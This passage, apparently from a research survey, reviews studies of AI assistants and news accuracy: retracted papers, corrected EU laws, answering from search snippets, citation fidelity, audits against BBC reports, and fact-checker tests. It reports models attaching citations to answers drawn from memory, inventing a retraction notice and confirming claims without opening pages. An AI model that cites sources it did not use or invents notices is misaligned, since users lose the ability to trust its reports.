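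It was much harder for corrections to reach copies on the open web than the official text. Gracia found 124 of 1,764 corrected legal errors repeated in a large collection of French and Italian web pages. The confirmed copy was outside the EU's own websites for 113 of them. The count of 124 is a minimum because the search stopped at five pages per error.

Models seem to know little about these corrections. Gracia asked five models, from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B, 59 questions for which the original and corrected laws give different answers, without providing any documents to consult. Of 295 answers, 70 matched the corrected version, 57 matched the erroneous one, and nearly all the rest matched neither. One answer was that the model did not know. The erroneous version made up 45% of the answers that matched either version, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between the two.

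Gracia then showed the models both versions and asked which one applied. The models picked the corrected text 53% of the time, and the four larger ones mostly chose whichever passage came second. Dating each passage and labeling it as the original or the correction made the question easy for those four, which chose correctly in 99 to 100% of cases. Mistral 7B chose correctly in only 65%.

This study warrants caution because a single AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading and grading, several of the planned quality checks failed, and Gracia is a co-founder of a company that sells related tools. Gracia also failed to show that the models' wrong answers came from those datasets. The contrast between labelled and unlabelled passages is large enough to hold despite most of these problems.

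In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the title and abstract of each of 161 retracted papers and asked whether the paper had been retracted. The papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and all were retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

| Model | Retracted papers it recognised | Retracted papers it called not retracted |
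|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% | 88% |

Even correct answers often came with wrong explanations. Gemma correctly identified a famous paper on superconductivity as retracted, but cited concerns about reproducibility and fabricated data, while the journal's notice gave other reasons. The models tended to recognise the same papers, so they had evidently learned something about a few well-known cases. When they called a paper sound, they often said this was because the abstract did not mention a retraction.

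That habit helps when the text does mention a retraction. Thelwall's comparison set of 34,070 supposedly sound papers mistakenly included three retracted ones, all with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. Given the full text, the models identified them in eight of nine attempts. Like Gracia's result, this suggests that a plain label in the right place helps far more than anything the model remembers.

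When given full texts, the models wrongly said a paper had been retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. But one of these answers included a fictitious retraction notice alleging plagiarism in a real paper. An assistant should therefore never report a retraction from memory without finding the notice. It also can't infer a retraction from the quality of the work, because when Thelwall asked the same models to look for clear errors of method, they reported such errors in between 58% and nearly 100% of papers, depending on the model and the journal.

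### Scoring an assistant's use of retracted work

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for how well an AI system avoids retracted papers:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations used as support)

An answer that supports its claims with five papers, one of which is retracted and not marked as retracted, scores 0.8. Mentioning a retracted paper to explain why it is wrong does not lower the score. The score is easy to calculate because the list of retractions is public.

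Chauhan estimates that a system that ignores retractions may still score about 0.998 on ordinary questions, because retractions are rare. The score is informative only on topics where retracted papers are common. Models have done badly on those topics. Chauhan cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the problems. In another test, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. All of these models are old as of December 2026.

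The formula also gives a perfect score to an answer with no citations, and padding can raise a score. If the assistant in the example cited 45 more sound papers for the same claims, its score would rise from 0.8 to 0.98, but the user would read the same false statement. Chauhan counts only citations that support a claim, which discourages irrelevant citations but not redundant ones.

The score would be misleading for news when outlets share a supplier. Suppose an assistant cites six articles for the missile strike in Tehran, all based on SalamPix's picture, and only one outlet has published a retraction. The formula gives 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, although the picture behind all six articles has been withdrawn. Counting root sources instead gives 1 − 1/1, or zero, because the only root source is the withdrawn picture.

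### How far this carries over to news

News has no equivalent of the Retraction Watch database. A scientific paper usually keeps its permanent identifier wherever people cite it, while an agency's item number generally disappears when a newspaper publishes the story under its own headline. Press Gazette's list is useful, but it covers only cases involving AI, and a journalist compiles it by hand. Without a full list of withdrawn news items, nobody can check what happened to each one, so news has no figure comparable to Wikipedia's 3.68 years or peS2o's 79%.

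The scientific figures should not be applied directly to news. Newspapers can change a web page within minutes, and news editors watch this week's front page more closely than Wikipedia's volunteers watch an old footnote. But readers also lose interest in a news story sooner, so there may be nobody to complain about an uncorrected copy. Either effect could outweigh the other.

The findings about memory probably apply to news too, at least older news. Thelwall chose papers whose retractions had been widely discussed, and the models still missed most of them. A correction at the bottom of a regional newspaper's article gets far less discussion. For a strike that happened this morning, the model has no memory that could be wrong, but a picture from 2022, such as the one from Mahabad, may already be in its training data with the original caption.

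Reasons for withdrawal also vary in both fields. In Gracia's sample of retraction notices, which often give several reasons, 27% cited errors or unreliable results, 10% duplicate publication and 7% falsified or fabricated data. A paper retracted as a duplicate may still be accurate. The note in *Science* shows that news is similar, so an assistant has to read the reason before it decides which claims to drop.

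### Answers from snippets

An assistant with a search engine could make up for gaps in its training knowledge if it used the search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 225 facts that had changed after their training ended, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for.

In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. The model searched PayPal's website, got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim with a link to an outdated article. The article was accurate when PayPal published it, and no list of unreliable websites would have excluded it.

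With its normal web search, Luna answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time. The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the current answer. The share of answers given without opening a page fell to 9.9% for Luna and ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3 8B. The search system can evidently make a large difference to how often the same model opens pages.

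| What the model did | Outdated answers | Citations that contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The rates combine all seven configurations, so part of the gap may reflect which models skip reading. Qwen3 8B, for example, opened the fewest pages and was the least accurate. A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading itself helps. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page in the search results, and never when the researchers gave it the same page. It had not opened a page in any of the 14 failures. Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 errors to eight out of 49.

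When the researchers asked the model for a source, 27 of the 33 citations it gave for outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with only six of 694 for current answers. Most people who ask an assistant hope to avoid opening links, but a user who clicked the link in an outdated answer would often have found the correct information.

Some models answered incorrectly even with the current page in the prompt. Walters and colleagues gave three models a short list of facts about a footballer, including one that named the player's old club, followed by an up-to-date Wikipedia page. They estimated which club each model favoured at successive stages of its internal processing. In the failed cases, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b favoured the new club for a while before the old one overtook it near the end, while in Gemma the old club stayed ahead throughout.

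The list of facts in that experiment resembles the notes an assistant might keep from earlier in a conversation. If those notes still include the claim that a missile hit the street, the assistant may repeat it even after reading the retraction. Changing the note would be safer than adding the correction underneath it.

The error rates in this study are fairly low, but it tested facts that had one clear current answer and a good page available. Most prompts also required the model to end with a fixed verdict and let it reply that it could not verify the claim. In a separate check, this format made Luna 17.5 points less likely to endorse false claims. Ordinary conversations lack that safeguard. A change of chief executive also gets new headlines, whereas a withdrawn picture may be noted only in a line at the foot of an old article.

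### Old pages that look current

An assistant that opens several pages still has to decide which is valid. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 144 difficult questions about changing facts. With web search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%.

To find where the models went wrong, the researchers reran each question with only the pages that contained the answer. If the model now succeeded, they put the other search results back, and if it failed again, they concluded that those results had distracted it. Distraction was the main cause of failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas Suzgun and colleagues had traced most errors on news questions to retrieval. The questions probably explain the difference, because many in Hu and colleagues'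 set came from a collection whose writers had revised each question until leading models failed.

A second experiment used documents chosen in advance and varied the pages added to the correct evidence. The added pages were outdated pages, pages that answered a slightly different question, old pages with a new date, and false pages that an AI had made by changing names in the correct ones. The models either read all the documents at once or first judged each one and discarded those they judged bad. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

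| Added to the correct evidence | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini, after discarding | Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.8 27B, after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.8 | – | 70.1 | – |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.8 | 58.3 |
| Re-dated and false pages as well | 43.1 | 57.6 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 43.1 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

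Outdated pages lowered accuracy only slightly when they kept their original dates. The re-dated and false pages lowered it much more, but the researchers added them together, so the table can't show how much of the drop came from the new dates. To measure the effect of dates separately, they swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages without changing the text, and accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of the correct and deliberately false pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

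The study's result on web addresses is the most relevant to contamination. The false pages normally had addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", which a model could easily distrust. The models relied heavily on addresses, and a false report in a trusted newspaper comes with the newspaper's real address. Judging the documents one by one also helped much less when the addresses were hidden. Even with the addresses visible, it cut the accuracy of a third model, GLM-4.7 Flash, from 34.8% to 19.8%.

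Old news can get a new date without any deception. An outlet may update an unrelated paragraph in an old article, or illustrate a new story with an old picture, as the Taiwanese outlets did with the two-month-old fake of Maduro in his cell. If the retraction appeared in January and the new article in March, an assistant that always prefers the most recent page will choose the fake over the retraction. The assistant needs to know when the picture first appeared, or when somebody last checked it.

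The study has only 144 questions, all in English, and a program generated its false pages. The researchers also found errors in the reference answers, 76% of them because the correct answer had changed since the reference was written.

### What an assistant can do

An assistant can help its users most by rechecking the root source. For the Tehran street, a second search for news of the strike would mostly find the same articles. A search for SalamPix with words such as "withdrawn" or "kill notice" would have found the reports about ANP's decision. The assistant should then read the whole page, including any editor's note. If the search system supplies a stored copy, the assistant needs to know its date, because a copy made before the withdrawal won't include it.

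If an article's page is missing, the assistant should search again. It might find a notice from the publisher, or a copy elsewhere that it should now treat with suspicion. If it finds no stated reason for the removal, it should tell the user that the article is no longer available, without repeating the claim as confirmed or saying that it was retracted. A stranger's post claiming that an agency has withdrawn a photo isn't enough evidence of a withdrawal, since a false notice can discredit a genuine report.

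Rechecking every claim before every answer would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to limit rechecks to claims that rest on one original source, claims that could hurt someone if wrong, and claims the assistant is about to reuse from an earlier answer. A single check the next day would have missed the problem at *Science*, which took three months to surface.

**Linking each claim to its origin** lets an assistant apply one retraction to every claim that relied on the retracted material. For each claim, the assistant would record the pages it read, their original source and the date. When ANP withdraws SalamPix's pictures, the assistant would look up SalamPix in its records, mark the pictures as withdrawn and reassess every claim that relied on them, whichever outlet it had cited. The same record could connect the two Florida newspapers through the name Hoskins and their shared text,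 so that if one removed its copy, the assistant would also doubt the other's.

Such a record depends on credit lines and bylines, so it will have gaps. Even a partial record is better than a list of links, and it gives the model the kind of label that worked so well in Gracia's experiment. The passage about the missile strike would include when the original report was published, when it was withdrawn, and why. Without those details, the passage looks as reliable as any other.

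The assistant should also tell the user when an earlier answer has changed, which needs no special technology within one conversation. It could write, "I said earlier that a missile had hit this street. The agency has since withdrawn the picture behind those reports, and I have found no other evidence of a strike there." This gives the reason for the change without claiming that no strike took place.

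Reaching a user who has left is harder. The assistant would need to keep its past answers and have permission to send messages, and users would soon ignore those messages if they got one for every corrected spelling. It would be reasonable to message them only when the change could affect a decision. Someone who asked whether it was safe to go home to that street should hear about the withdrawal even if they never ask again.

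## Audits of assistants on same-day news and their citations

Most of the experiments so far used documents that researchers had chosen or written. In an audit, researchers question a commercial assistant that runs its own search, which gives a better idea of what users receive. Suzgun and colleagues audited six chatbots on each day's news from 9 to 22 February 2026. The best one answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, judged against BBC reports.

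### Six chatbots and the day's BBC reports

Each day the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six regional BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. These services have their own journalists and do more than translate an English feed. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per service, each with five answer options, about details such as a figure, a place or a name. One question was which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Over 14 days this came to 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

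The researchers tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces with web search on, so the consumer apps may behave differently. The table shows how often each model was right, how often it cited any page, and how often it cited the BBC. The BBC figures for the two Gemini models come from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

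| Model | Correct answers | Cited any page | Cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |

These are high scores. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems with search got about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. All six models in the audit are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which may do better. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead over Grok 4 means little, because Flash wrote the questions.

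Search accounted for much of the accuracy. With search switched off, the models got only 51% to 61% of the US & Canada questions right. That is still far above the 20% expected from random guessing, so they could often work out a likely answer from what they already knew.

Multiple choice also made the task easier, because a model can rule out options without finding the right page. On 6 April 2026 the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, although the models' ranking did not change. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

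Some of that drop may reflect caution, because the graders marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong, just as they did invented figures. That is a fair way to measure usefulness for most questions about the day's news. But it would also penalise an assistant for abstaining when the only evidence is one supplier's picture, even though abstaining may then be the best answer.

### The Hindi gap and the causes of error

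The chatbots averaged 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on questions from each of the other five services. Every model did worst in Hindi. They all wrote fluent Hindi, so the researchers attribute the gap mainly to search. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%, a figure it took from an English-language shipping website.

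Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi carried more local news than the other services, and the models did worse on local news in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from the United States, which may have favoured English pages. Still, the pattern is a concern for anyone who asks about a local event in a local language. Someone who asked in Persian about the Tehran street might get foreign outlets' copies of an agency picture and miss a report by a nearby resident. The audit did not include Persian, so this is a guess.

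Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the model found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the right subject that gave different details, as GPT-5 did with the seafarers. The model overrode what it had read in 8.2% of cases, misread the right page in 3.3%, and dropped or misapplied a qualifier such as "proposed" in 1.5%. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so these shares are approximate.

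The multiple-choice format probably also hides some misreadings. A chatbot that turns "allegedly shows a strike" into "shows a strike" has made a serious mistake but can still choose the right option out of five.

### Questions with a false premise

Users often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To test how chatbots handle such errors, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in questions from the US & Canada service and gave 100 of these questions to each of four models. A sixth option let the model reject the other five. They also checked whether the model pointed out the false premise in its reasoning.

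| Model | Correct answers | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On ordinary questions from the same days, these models had scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5's 19% was barely better than guessing.

One of the altered questions stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 gave the son's birth name and cited a Wikipedia page that confirmed it, but a user would still have thought that a living man was dead.

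Grok 4 detected fewer false premises than Claude or Gemini 3 Pro but got the most answers right, apparently because its search often found the correct facts anyway. Claude detected most of the false premises but then often chose a wrong option. Claude's behaviour might be more helpful in a conversation than its score suggests, since a user who learns that the question contains a mistake can check it.

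The researchers treat these results as a probe of weaknesses, not an estimate of everyday error rates. The questions were all in English and covered four days, and an AI model made the alterations. The test was easier than a contaminated news story in one respect, because accurate reports were available to contradict each false premise. But a February search about the Tehran street would have found respected outlets that seemed to confirm the claim.

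### Chatbots that never cite the BBC

Chatbots that cited pages more often were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5 gave a link in almost every answer but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and ranked third. Across the six models, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which could easily be chance, though a sample this small could reveal only a very strong relationship. The individual cases still show that a link is poor evidence that an answer is right.

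Three of the six models almost never cited the BBC, although every question came from a BBC article. The reason is probably mostly legal. The BBC uses its robots.txt file to keep AI crawlers out and has threatened legal action against Perplexity for taking its content. Companies that respect those restrictions will cite the BBC less, however good their search is. Grok 4's BBC citation rate of 28.5% may mean that xAI follows the restrictions less strictly. The Gemini figures may be too low because those models often returned redirect links that hid the page's address.

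Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 90.4% of the answers right without citing the BBC once, presumably because it found the same facts in other outlets. Relying on other outlets becomes a weakness when the BBC corrects a fact. Suppose the BBC reports that 40 people died in a strike, four other outlets repeat the number, and the next morning the BBC changes it to 14. An assistant that can't open the BBC's page will still find the old number in four outlets, and will miss the correction unless they update their articles too.

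In one example from the audit, BBC Arabic reported in mid-February that Moroccan authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods. GPT-5 gave the number as 50,000 and cited two secondary sources with that figure in their headlines. The figure may well have been accurate earlier in the flood, but an assistant could not tell from such a headline that the number had since more than tripled.

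There are two reasons to interpret the BBC figures cautiously. They count citations, but a model may read a page without citing it. Relying on other outlets can also protect an assistant if the BBC's report is false, but only if those outlets did their own reporting. An assistant that can't open the original can at least say so: "These outlets attribute the number to the BBC, whose article I could not read."

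### Why the EBU and the BBC found more problems

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published much worse results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%.

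The two studies measured different things.

| | Suzgun and colleagues | EBU and BBC |
|---|---|---|
| When | February 2026 | May and June 2025 |
| Questions | Details from same-day BBC articles | 30 questions that audiences had really asked |
| Form of answer | A choice of five options | Ordinary text |
| Grader | A program | Journalists at the broadcasters |
| What counted as a failure | The wrong option | A significant problem with accuracy, sources, context, editorialising, or the line between opinion and fact |

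Sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU study. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, such as a claim that the linked page did not support, or no link at all. They found significant problems with accuracy in 20% of answers and with context in 14%. The Stanford audit did not mark an answer wrong for having a broken link.

Gemini's results show how much it matters whether an audit scores sources. It did worst in the EBU study, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. In the Stanford audit, a Gemini model came first. Google had released newer models in between, but Gemini's poor result in 2025 came mainly from problems with its sources, which affected 72% of its answers, and the Stanford audit's accuracy score did not count such problems.

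On the closest comparable measure, the Stanford audit found a higher error rate than the EBU's. The models it tested got about 29% of questions wrong when they had to answer in their own words, whereas the EBU's journalists found serious inaccuracy in 20% of answers. The Stanford questions required a single exact detail, while the EBU's included some very easy ones, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

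The EBU study is more informative about stories that keep changing. Excluding problems with sources, the journalists found significant faults in 47% of answers about the changing death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers to the World Cup question.

It also reports that Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, instructing it to use Radio France's material where possible. Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France programme as if it were news, altered one of the quotations, and linked to an unrelated video from The Telegraph. A list of reliable outlets would not have stopped Gemini from treating the satire as news, because Radio France is a reliable broadcaster.

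The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome. The EBU said in its press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. That is a reason to look closely at what counted as "significant", though the journalists also recorded improvement. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

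The assistants refused to answer only 17 of all 3,113 questions (0.5%), including local ones that individual broadcasters added. The refusal rate was 3% in the BBC's first round. The drop is an improvement if the assistants had good evidence for the additional answers. But 45% of answers had significant problems, so the assistants often seem to have answered when they should have been more cautious.

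### Copied articles and missing searches

In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism also found that AI search tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, they took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The paid versions of the tools were more often confidently wrong than the free ones.

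The tools also made up links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee that the company's tool would cite the publisher correctly. The tools included Grok-2 and an early version of Grok-3, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

In a more recent case, assistants failed before they chose any sources. Hours after Nicolás Maduro's capture on 3 January 2026, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity said credible reporting did not support the premise and suggested that the claims probably came from misinformation. Wired considered this normal for models whose training data ended before the event.

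The Tow Center disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the fault lay in how the system determines when to search. Searching takes time and money, and assistants do it only when an automated process determines that it is necessary. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so put less computing power into the answer.

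One repeated question is weak evidence of how often this happens, but other audits may miss it. Suzgun and colleagues turned search on and began their questions with a date, such as "Today is February 10, 2026". The date is a strong hint that the model's memory will not be enough, and people rarely start their questions that way.

Denying a real event can do as much harm as believing a fake picture. Maduro's capture was real, although many of the pictures of it were fake. If a user had asked ChatGPT about one of those pictures, it would have wrongly said that the capture was invented. An assistant should never tell a user that a recent event did not happen without first searching for it.

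### Whether cited pages support the answers

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined citations on a much larger scale. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and put them to ten models with web search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 pairs of a sentence and its source. GPT-4o mini scored each pair from 1 to 5 on three measures, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

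| Measure | An example of a failure | Share of citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: does the sentence reflect the page? | The claim is not on the page | 30.6% |
| Suitability: is this type of source credible on this subject? | A personal blog for a medical question | 27.1% |
| Alignment: does the page's purpose fit the question? | An advertisement for a factual question | 5.1% |

Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o mini's classifications. The close similarity between the fidelity figure and the EBU study's 31% for problems with sources is a coincidence. The EBU counted answers, and one answer may have a dozen citations.

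Models that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations went to unsuitable types of source, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku had the lowest fidelity failure rate, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations went to unsuitable types of source. Models from the same company had similar profiles, and the company accounted for 88% to 96% of the differences between models on each measure. Seo and colleagues suspect that each company's search system is responsible, which is plausible, though training and default settings also differ between companies.

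Even a low failure rate affects many users when answers have many citations. Claude Sonnet failed on fidelity in 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers had at least one such failure. If the failures had occurred at random, about 83% of answers with that many citations would have had one, so the failures seem to have been concentrated in some of the answers. On all three measures combined, the share of answers with at least one flawed citation ranged from 71.3% to 96.1%, depending on the model.

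Readers can't tell from an answer alone how good its citations are. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of their citations failed on fidelity. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed on fidelity.

The questions were not about news, and the researchers chose communities where companies have an interest in shaping the answers, so the rates may not apply to a question about a missile strike. The measures would also miss fabricated material. Suitability depends on the type of source and the subject, so an article with a fabricated quotation would get the same score as any other article of its type on the same subject. An assistant that summarised the article accurately would also pass on fidelity.

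### Answers from memory with a link attached

A page can also support an answer that the model did not get from it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They gave a model a question and five passages, and picked out a number, often a year, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They then replaced it with a false number throughout the passages and asked again. The model had used the passages if it now gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original number.

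The share of answers that came from memory was 1.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B (the smallest model), 13.3% for Qwen2.5 14B and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest of the six models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, so a citation did not mean that the model had used the passages.

Changing a number on a page closely resembles correcting an article, except that here the new number was false. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how often a model might repeat an uncorrected number and cite the corrected page for it.

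An automated check might not catch the problem either. After the researchers had edited the passages, an answer from memory always contradicted the page it cited. Yet a standard program that estimates whether a text supports a claim did no better than guessing at separating these answers from the ones that had used the passages. Three other programs of the same kind did no better. A larger model may be a better checker, since GPT-4o mini agreed well with human judges in the study by Seo and colleagues, but passing an automated check does not by itself show that a cited page supports the answer.

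The models also relied on memory more often when the false number was less plausible. When the researchers moved a date by two to five years, Qwen2.5 14B answered from memory in 8.5% of cases, compared with 17.6% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A forger who changes a small detail would therefore have a better chance of misleading a model than one who invents something absurd.

In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave both the number from the passages and the number from its training, and flagged that the source seemed to be wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. It would be useful in a news assistant, because the user would get both numbers and a reason to check them.

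Abbas and colleagues tested only small open-weight models and did not ask about current events. Answering from memory is also less of a problem with new events. Qwen2.5 7B did so in 13.2% of the cases where it could produce the number without any passages, and in 2.9% of those where it could not.

### When the press supplies the answer key

In the Stanford audit, the correct answer was whatever the BBC article gave. That is a sensible test of whether an assistant can keep up with the news, but not of whether it would recognise a false report. If the BBC had published a fabricated quotation, an assistant that repeated it would have received full marks.

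Suppose an audit grades answers against an outlet's reports, and ten of its 1,000 questions are about fabricated ones. An assistant that always repeats the outlet scores 100%. A more careful assistant that answers the other 990 questions correctly and rejects all ten fabrications scores 99%.

Ten questions out of 1,000 hardly change the overall score, so the audit's results on ordinary news still hold. But because fabrications are rare, the audit provides almost no data on how assistants handle them. If one BBC item in 1,000 had contained a fabrication, about two of the 2,100 questions would have come from such items. The questions were also about facts in the text, so a fake picture beside an accurate article would not have affected them.

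Ordinary mistakes in the answer key are easier to find than fabrications. The BBC reported that 125 million viewers had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million, and the audit marked it wrong. According to the sources Gemini had found, the game itself averaged 124.9 million viewers and the half-time show 128.2 million. If those sources were right, Gemini chose the wrong answer, but the BBC had also given the game's audience instead of the half-time show's. An assistant that gave 128.2 million as a free-form answer would then have been correct but marked wrong.

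In another case, the BBC put the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek* at about six million. Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from the figures for each season and was marked wrong for answering five million. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that a model can lose marks for being more precise than the article. They attribute 490 errors, or 3.9% of all answers, to a source with different details. In some of these cases, that source may have been better than the article.

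*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) uses many more outlets but has the same difficulty. The test collects articles about major events listed on Wikipedia, mostly from about 100 outlets the researchers consider reputable. GPT-5.1 then writes questions that each require facts from more than one article. Accuracy on 200 questions about events in November and December 2025 ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B to 90% for GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's own search.

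Scores depended heavily on the search system. With the researchers' search tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% and GPT-5.2 scored 74%. When each model used its own company's search, Claude's score fell to 40% and GPT-5.2's rose to 90%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers could not control how many searches the companies' systems ran, but it is still a reason not to judge an assistant by its model alone.

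The list of reputable outlets includes the BBC, Deutsche Welle and the international edition of Der Spiegel. It also includes the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, as well as Newsmax and the Washington Examiner, which both published columns by the invented consultant Raphael Badani. Using several articles per question offers limited protection, because the instructions told GPT-5.1 to write questions that combine different facts from different articles, and not to use a second article merely to confirm the first. A false detail in one article could therefore end up in the answer key.

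The answer key was checked only against the articles it came from. GPT-5.1 answered each question again from those articles, and a person then confirmed that the answer was consistent with them. These checks can catch a misreading, but they can't show that an article is false. The test also leaves out facts that are likely to change, such as the number of victims, which makes marking easier but excludes the questions on which corrections matter most.

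Human graders are better placed, because a journalist can know that a story is false even if the cited page supports it, but they can only mark down errors they know about. Deutsche Welle's journalists took part in the EBU study, in which each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. If they had graded an answer about the Tehran street in February 2026, before anyone had questioned SalamPix, they would have had good reason to accept a link to their own website.

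An audit of live news could address part of the problem by grading each answer twice. The auditors would save each answer with its date and the pages it cited, then grade it that day and again some months later, after outlets had published corrections and retractions. They would give separate scores to questions whose correct answer had changed and to answers that had named the root source or warned that only one existed. Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension with questions whose answers change as events unfold. Grading twice would still miss any fabrication that remained undiscovered at the second date. Tests built on known falsehoods avoid this problem because the correct answer is known from the start.

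## Tests with fabricated images and false stories

Fact-checkers can run unusually useful tests of assistants after they learn that a claim is false but before they publish that finding. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began doing this in February 2026. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before it published its fact checks and six from afterwards.

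### Before and after a fact check

For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question a reader might ask, and Full Fact put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models. It asked again after its article went online. The table counts the items on its list that each model got wrong. Several models often failed on the same item, so the columns add up to more than 33 and six.

| Model | Wrong before the fact check | Wrong afterwards |
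|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

These are not error rates, because the list has only the failures and no total number of questions.

Fourteen of the first 33 items were fake or altered pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire. Another 13 were clips from a different place or time, or from a video game or television series. The other six were text claims.

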